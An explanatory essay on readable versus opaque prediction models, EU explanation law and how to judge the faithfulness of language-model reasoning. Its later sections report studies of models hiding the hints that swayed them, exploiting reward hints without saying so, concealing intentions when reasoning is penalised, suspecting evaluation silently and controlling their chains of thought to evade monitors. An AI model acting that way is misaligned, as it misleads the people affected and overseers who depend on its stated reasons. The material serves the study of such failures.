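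Rudin describes an algorithm called CORELS that solved this problem in under a minute for criminal records from Broward County, Florida. Its model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The model's error rates on that data were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs.

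Models with fewer inputs are also less prone to data-entry errors. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). If the form asks only for age, sex and prior offences, about 3% will.

Experts designed COMPAS from surveys without using machine learning, so a readable model that matches its accuracy may still be less accurate than the best opaque models. Rudin also cites studies in which readable models predicted arrests about as accurately as standard machine learning methods.

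### How much accuracy readable models lose

Kabir and colleagues say that more readable models are often less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of loan applications. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms on a fixed data set. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions by more than the difference between algorithms. This is a real advantage, but the evidence comes from one project, which Rudin worked on.

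More recent comparisons suggest that the loss in accuracy on tabular data is often small but not always zero. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque combinations of models were slightly more accurate than decision trees and rule lists.

The size of the gap depends on the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) discusses generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. Anyone can plot and read these curves. The models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small data sets, but perform worse where the outcome depends on combinations of many features. For example, a purely additive model could not represent the income × savings term that the lender added to its formula.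 Boosted trees generally beat neural networks on tabular data, so an additive model that matches a neural network may still be less accurate than boosted trees.

The choice of readable method matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 of them on 216 data sets. When the task was to predict a number, two methods dominated: explainable boosting machines, a kind of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Methods that explicitly kept the model small took significantly longer to train. A developer who tries one old decision tree algorithm and gives up may therefore overestimate the drawbacks of readable models.

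*XNNTab* (2025), a neural network that its developers call interpretable, narrows the performance gap between readable and opaque models. It beat other readable models on nearly all the data sets tested, and on two it matched every opaque model in the main comparison, including boosted trees. But it bases its predictions on features it has learned, so people can understand its explanations only as well as they understand those features.

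Readable models are harder to build for images and text because a single pixel or letter means little on its own. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision but argues that developers can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy. *This Looks Like That* (2019), by Chen, Li and colleagues including Rudin, presents a bird classifier that compares parts of a photograph with stored examples. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same designs. A neural network still computes how similar two image parts are, so the reader learns that a wing matched a stored wing but not which of its properties made it match. For open-ended writing and conversation, no model that people can read in full performs nearly as well as a large language model.

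### Large models and unclear inputs

A simple type of model can still be too big to read. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 possible endpoints. Each applicant's explanation is only ten answers long, but an auditor may have to examine 1,023 questions to understand the whole tree. Rudin accepts that a large model can give short explanations of individual decisions. Such an explanation is still faithful, but it does not show how the lender treats other people.

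The inputs can also be opaque. If the points card had a line for "credit agency score below 600", the arithmetic would be easy to follow, but the applicant would not know why the score was low, because the agency's scoring method would be unreadable.

An input with a clear name can stand in for something else. Postcode, for example, may carry information about race, and reading the scorecard would not show how much of postcode's weight comes from its link to race. When inputs such as income and debt are correlated, retraining can also move points from one to the other with little effect on accuracy.

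Even a readable score takes some care to interpret, because each extra point may not add the same amount of risk. Rudin shows a scorecard for the risk of arrest within three years, on which a score of 0 means a 26.9% risk, 1 means 50.0%, 3 means 88.1% and 4 means 95.3%. Going from 0 to 1 raises the risk by 23 percentage points, but going from 3 to 4 raises it by only 7.

### Faithful explanations of bad rules

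A readable model accurately shows what it learned, including mistakes. *FlagGAM* (2026), which introduces a readable model for uses such as credit screening, warns that the model's rules may reflect bias, measurement errors or the way people collected the data.

Suppose clerks at a lender's northern branch wrongly record 30% of repaid loans as defaults. If 10% of the branch's borrowers really default, the recorded default rate will be 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 37%. A model trained on this data could add a line to the card giving 2 points to anyone who applies at that branch. If an applicant is refused a loan because of those points, the card will faithfully explain the decision, even though the rule results from the clerks' errors.

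The card makes the rule visible, which gives someone a chance to question it, but a manager may find it believable that the northern branch has riskier customers. Rudin is too confident that people would notice such problems. Rudin writes that a medical network's reliance on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the equipment, would never have gone unnoticed with a readable model, or even with an explained one. In the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, post hoc explanations alone did not lead people to reject models with planted shortcuts, which counts mainly against Rudin's claim about explained models.

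### Whether people notice a readable model's mistakes

The best-known test of readable models found that showing people a model's formula made them worse at catching its large errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the main design, participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some participants saw how the model weighted the features, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price.

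People who saw the formula with two features were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped. Those who saw a formula were also less able to correct the model's large mistakes, such as overpricing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them and drew their attention away from the unusual apartment.

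This shows that a faithful explanation may not help a person decide when to overrule a model. The readable models were still faithful, since everyone who saw the formula saw the real one. The participants were not professional valuers, and an auditor who spends a day studying a formula might do better than someone who glances at it beside each prediction. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* also describes a study of public policy tasks that found readable models were not inherently easier to explain. A lender should therefore test its loan officers on cases where the model is known to be wrong.

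### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act addresses data quality, robustness and transparency in separate articles, but none of them sets a test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. For high-risk systems, *Article 10* covers data, *Article 13* transparency towards deployers (the organisations that use a system), and *Article 15* accuracy and robustness. *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when they are affected by decisions based on most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring.

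In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed some of these rules. The dates below are for systems listed in Annex III. For AI in products regulated under Annex I, the first three articles apply from 2 August 2028.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it require a faithful explanation? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Relevant and representative data, as free of errors as possible, with checks for bias | No, it does not mention explanations | 2 December 2027 |
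| Article 13 | A system that deployers can interpret, with correct and complete instructions | Not expressly; it requires disclosure to deployers, including any features that help explain the output | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, with accuracy levels stated in the instructions | No, it concerns the system's performance | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly, though a false account would hardly be meaningful | 2 August 2026 |

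The July regulation did not postpone the right in Article 86, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the Act's general start date stayed the same. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is uncertain whether anyone can rely on the right before then. If a private lender's system is already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply, those rules will cover it only after a significant change to its design.

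The EU's data protection regulation already comes closer to requiring faithfulness. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The assessment company told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. But the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

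The court ruled that people subject to fully automated decisions with significant effects have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". This excludes an explanation that sounds reasonable but describes a different calculation. The ruling largely resolves a question Rudin raised in 2018, whether the regulation required explanations to be accurate. The company must also explain any difference between its real assessment and the one it described.

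The ruling does not require a readable model. Sending someone a detailed description of every step is not enough, and neither is sending a complex formula, which most people could not understand. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can work this out for an opaque model by changing the inputs and running the model again.

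The person may still be unable to check that the explanation is true. A company that considers the necessary information a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling gives no method for testing faithfulness, so the regulator would still need the kinds of tests used on post hoc explanations. The European consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must likewise let people challenge decisions effectively.

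### Deciding between a readable and an opaque model

A lender can start by training several readable models and the best opaque one on the same data. Rudin proposes requiring companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are, but the comparison is useful even when the law doesn't demand it. Suppose the best readable model and the opaque one disagree on 60 of 1,000 test loans, and the opaque one is right on 35 of those and the readable one on 25. The opaque model is one percentage point more accurate on the test, but two equally accurate models would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, so the lender would have little reason to give up readability.

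A readable model is usually the better choice when the data have a modest number of meaningful inputs and the difference in accuracy is small. The case for one is stronger if people need to contest individual decisions, or if staff must combine the score with facts that are not among the model's inputs. For example, a judge who can see how a risk score is calculated can tell whether it already accounts for the seriousness of the current charge. Readability also matters more when outsiders cannot run the model, because they cannot test a post hoc explanation.

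An opaque model makes more sense for images, sound and text, or where complex combinations of features matter. If it correctly diagnoses 200 more patients in every 10,000, a gain of two percentage points, that may matter more than having a readable rule. Its developers should make narrow claims that reviewers can test, such as what would happen if a particular input changed, and give reviewers enough access to test them. If the explanations fail those tests, the model is a poor choice for fully automated decisions about people in the EU, because the Court of Justice held that complexity does not relieve a company of its duty to explain.

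## Judging the reasons a language model gives

A language model that assesses loan applications can give its reasons in ordinary English, so readers don't need a scorecard or a list of attributions. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. A chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer, can therefore influence that answer, while reasons it writes afterwards cannot. This makes a chain of thought look like a record of the decision as it happens.

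But the text is only part of the computation. For every token, the model also calculates thousands of internal numbers, called activations, and an answer can form in these without appearing in the text. Suppose the applicant's file contains a note from the branch manager predicting a refusal. The model could refuse the application because of the note and still write three sensible sentences about the applicant's debts.

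Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can fail to match the computation:

- **Rationalisation:** the model has already settled on an answer, and the text only justifies it.
- **Scaffolding:** the model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't describe what it computes.
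- **Hidden code:** the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader cannot see.

Each problem needs its own test. Planting a hint in the question can expose rationalisation. Deleting or corrupting steps of the reasoning shows whether the answer depends on them. A drop in the model's performance when the reasoning is reworded without changing its meaning suggests a hidden code.

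### The hint test

The hint test works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those cases have reasoning that mentions the hint.

If the model switches its answer on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the rate is 10/40 = 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint did not change the answer. With only 40 switches, the true rate could be from about 14% to 40%.

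The rate does not show how often hints change a model's answers. A model that switches its answer on four questions and mentions the hint once also scores 25%, but it fails to mention the hint for three switches instead of 30. Some switches may also be due to chance, since many systems choose their words partly at random. Asking each question several times with and without the hint helps separate these from switches caused by the hint.

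*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this approach to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by cutting their reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

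In 2025, Anthropic researchers used six types of hint to extend the hint test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, detailed explanation is not a sign of a faithful one.

### Twelve open-weight models

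In March 2026, Young reported results for 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 academic and graduate-level science questions without a hint and with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

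A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), gives the counts for five of the hints. Each hint had 5,976 chances (12 × 498) to change an answer.

| Hint | Switched answers | Hint acknowledged | Switches without acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked or unauthorised information | 3,232 | 79.4% | 667 |
| Details of how a grader scores answers | 2,829 | 77.7% | 631 |
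| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 937 |
| A tag in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 461 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 419 |

The earlier-answer hint has the worst rate but the fewest hidden influences, because models seldom followed it. Someone choosing a model needs both numbers.

Young concludes that a model's family and training method predict its rate better than its size does. That may be true, but 12 models from nine families differ in too many ways to show which part of the training matters.

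All these hints pointed to wrong answers, which may make the models look more open than they usually are. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. Similarly, a loan assessor who follows the branch manager's notes may be least likely to mention them when the manager is right.

Many users see only the final answer, which mentions hints much less often than the reasoning does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one. In 55.4% of cases, the reasoning contained such words but the answer did not. Both contained them in 32.4% of cases, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained any of the words.

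Part of this gap may arise because the reasoning is longer than the answer. The reasoning typically runs to thousands of tokens, so search words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" can appear there by chance. *Lie to Me* suggests that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgment in their answers, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. A fairer test would check whether answers omit the hint more often than they omit the other reasons in the same chain of thought. Whatever the cause, people who read only the answer usually don't learn about the hint.

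### What counts as acknowledging a hint

The measured rate also depends on the scoring method. Young scored the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways. A search for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave an overall rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three AI judges for the cases without a match raised it to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer, the rate was 69.7%.

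The scorers disagreed most on cases where the hint was a professor's opinion. The patterns and panel together accepted 97.3% of those cases, while Sonnet accepted 53.9%. The patterns and panel check whether the reasoning mentions the hint, while Sonnet checks whether it admits that the answer depended on the hint. Suppose the reasoning notes that a professor favours C, promises to check, and then presents a chemical argument for C. It would pass the first test but not the second. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of these cases, compared with about 53.7% if each had given out the same number of passes at random.

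The choice of scorer also changes which model looks best. The last column below comes from the keyword search.

| Model | Acknowledged, patterns and panel | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Hint words in the reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% | 23.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 81.0% | 88.3% |
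| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% | 32.6% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with one method and seventh with the other. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale has the best reasoning by Sonnet's standard, but its users would rarely find the hint in its answers. Anthropic reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, which is lower than either figure here, though that study also used different prompts and another version of the model.

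Young does not claim that any of the scorers is correct. Sonnet's standard is more useful to an applicant who wants to know why a lender refused a loan, because a passing mention of the manager's note does not reveal that the note decided the case. A buyer comparing two models should use the same questions, hints and scorer for both, and have people check a sample of the scores.

### Whether an unmentioned hint matters

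Some researchers think hint tests make chains of thought look less useful than they are. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that reasoning can be informative even when it is not strictly faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites their work and a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down because doing so takes almost no work. A harder task, such as checking whether a household could afford a mortgage under several interest rates, takes many steps. If the model cannot do them all internally, it has to write some of them out, where a reader can check them.

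The two sides mean different things by "faithful". In a hint test, reasoning is faithful if it names the factor that changed the answer. METR's argument is about whether the reasoning contains enough information for a monitor, a person or program that looks for dangerous behaviour. A chain of thought can leave out a professor's opinion and still reveal a long plan to sabotage a program. This may be enough for a safety team, but an applicant needs to know about the one note that decided the case.

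Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, use a third meaning, in which each step should depend on the earlier steps that logically support it. They measure how much information the model takes from those steps (D₂) and how much more it takes from the rest of its earlier reasoning (D₁), and define

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Suppose a model writes that an applicant's debts are 45% of income. If the model takes 0.9 bits of information from the steps that state the debts and income, and 0.3 bits from an unrelated earlier remark, the unfaithfulness is 0.3/1.2 = 25%. On mathematical and multi-step questions, Liu and colleagues found that models with more unfaithful answers were less certain of them. They found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and whether the answers were right, so accuracy is a poor substitute for checking the reasoning.

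Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that models reason mainly in their internal states and that their written reasoning shows only part of this process. Wang cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit of written reasoning on some tasks. In other experiments, a model's internal states indicated whether its answer was correct before it had finished writing the relevant reasoning. Wang accepts that written reasoning is most useful to monitors when a task requires explicit steps. The disagreement is partly about how much a model can do without writing.

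Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's September 2026 report that GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and can complete many more tasks without any chain of thought. This weakens the METR argument for such models, because fewer tasks force them to write out their reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra is also substantially better than earlier OpenAI models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. Anthropic reported a slight increase in this ability for Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for length, and described the model's reasoning as harder to monitor than before but still legible. A model would need this ability to hide something in its reasoning deliberately, but having the ability doesn't necessarily mean it hides anything.

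These results come from the developers' own tests, which differ too much to compare directly. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies reports a set of tests covering rationalisation, scaffolding and hidden codes. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning when it audits its latest models, although less in the more powerful ones.

### How training shapes the stated reasons

Developers often reward a reasoning model for correct final answers, which gives it no direct incentive to describe its reasoning accurately. *Lie to Me* reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, this kind of training at first made models modestly more likely to mention the hints they used, but further training brought no more improvement. When training led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

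Davies and Bearman cite evidence that penalising a model for particular content in its reasoning encourages it to hide bad intentions without changing its behaviour. If a developer has trained a model this way, reasoning that looks clean is only weak evidence that the model's intentions are good.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses "faithful" in another sense, to describe output that stays true to a source document. In 65.1% of one set of cases, a Claude Sonnet model wrote in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without saying so. Both models failed the task, but Claude's reasoning may have been the more faithful explanation because it gave a reason for the departure.

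Developers can also train a model to recognise what influences it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour in a model and edits the prompt to discover the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function whose inputs were named "max" and "min", giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

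They then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change the models' own behaviour. The models improved substantially on new cases and on questions about planted hints, even though the training didn't include hint questions. This matters because training on hints alone may mostly teach a model to pass hint tests. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier method that gained 35 percentage points on hint questions but only 2 on more general ones.

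The trained models answered yes or no to an edit that someone else had suggested. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words, which is what a loan applicant needs, gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues also trained models to make each reasoning step depend more on the steps that support it, without losing accuracy. But this training would not reveal the influence of a note that the reasoning never mentions.

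### Rewording the question

Comparing a model's answers to reworded versions of a question can reveal influences that a single answer would not. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, as a failure of consistency. Suppose a loan officer submits the same application twice, once adding "I think we should approve this" and once "I think we should refuse this". If the model agrees both times, both sets of reasons may sound plausible, but at least one decision depended on the officer's opinion.

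Pres and colleagues propose scoring groups of answers together. In the simplest version, a pair of answers scores 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training raises the average score while keeping the usual goals. The same method could reward a model whose description of its own behaviour matches what it does. They argue for a research direction and do not measure how often stated reasons change with the wording. They also cite experiments in which consistency training increased sycophancy.

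Consistent reasons can still be false, just as stable attributions can. A model that always bases refusals on postcode but always gives debt as the reason would pass a rewording test.

### Describing activations in words

If the written reasoning can leave out what mattered, researchers with access to the model can look at its activations instead. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, translates them into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. They train the two together to reduce

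error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V(h) is its description and R turns the description back into numbers. They report the result as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − error / (error from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA gives 0.3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

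In an experiment resembling a hint test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, while the NLA's descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, turned the old and new versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers much more often. This shows that the activations affected the answer, which the description alone could not establish.

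NLAs also helped trace a fault to the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLAs' descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

In another study, the researchers looked for signs that the model suspected it was taking a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts. On 7 of those 10, the model never expressed the suspicion in words. Nobody can directly observe what the model suspected, so the researchers checked whether making the tests more realistic reduced these signs, and it generally did.

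The descriptions also contain many false details, such as quotations that are not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. They recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is worded less cautiously, with the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

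### What the reconstruction score leaves out

Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) that training a natural language autoencoder rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, whether or not they explain what it does. They imagine a description with two claims, that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, in which case the second could be false without raising the reconstruction error. They compare this with a chain of thought, where training can reward the answer without checking the account of how the model reached it.

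Šekrst and Geld are right about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. The odd-number experiment is better evidence because it changes the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that it shows a causal effect, but not that the activation represents a belief about rewards. The activation could, for example, represent the instructions. This objection matters more when an NLA suggests a hidden suspicion or goal, where independent checks are hardest, than when someone only wants to know whether the reward influenced the answer.

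*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also examines what we can infer about each claim in a description from a good reconstruction score. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by changing the training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, they replaced the single reconstructed activation with a range of activations that would fit the description. This limited the growth of false claims during training while keeping the gains in useful information.

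An explanation with fewer false claims would not necessarily reveal why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing tested this in November 2026 with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They collected 438 wrong answers that a misleading hint had caused and 438 that the model also gave without the hint. An AI judge read the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and estimated whether the hint had caused each answer. Improvements to the NLA raised most of its other scores but not its score on this test, and training beyond the first 100 rounds didn't raise it either.

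Karvonen and colleagues found a similar limit with everyday prompts. They asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent's predictions were no better with an NLA or either of two other tools for reading activations than with the transcript alone. The NLA's descriptions almost always covered both the feature in question and the behaviour, but they included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

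### Running the model again

Anyone who can run the model can test more directly whether something influenced it. The lender can submit the application 30 times with the manager's note and 30 times without it. If the model refuses 27 times with the note and 9 times without it, the note influenced the decision, regardless of the reasons the model gives. Chains of thought and NLA descriptions are still useful for choosing what to remove.

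The lender should test the stated reason in the same way. If the model cites the applicant's debts, the lender can leave the note in place, lower the debts to a level it would normally accept, and run the application again. If the model still refuses 27 times out of 30, either the debts didn't matter or the note was enough to cause the refusal on its own. Lowering the debts with the note removed would help show which. If refusals then drop well below nine in 30, the debts do matter, but the model's explanation left out the note.
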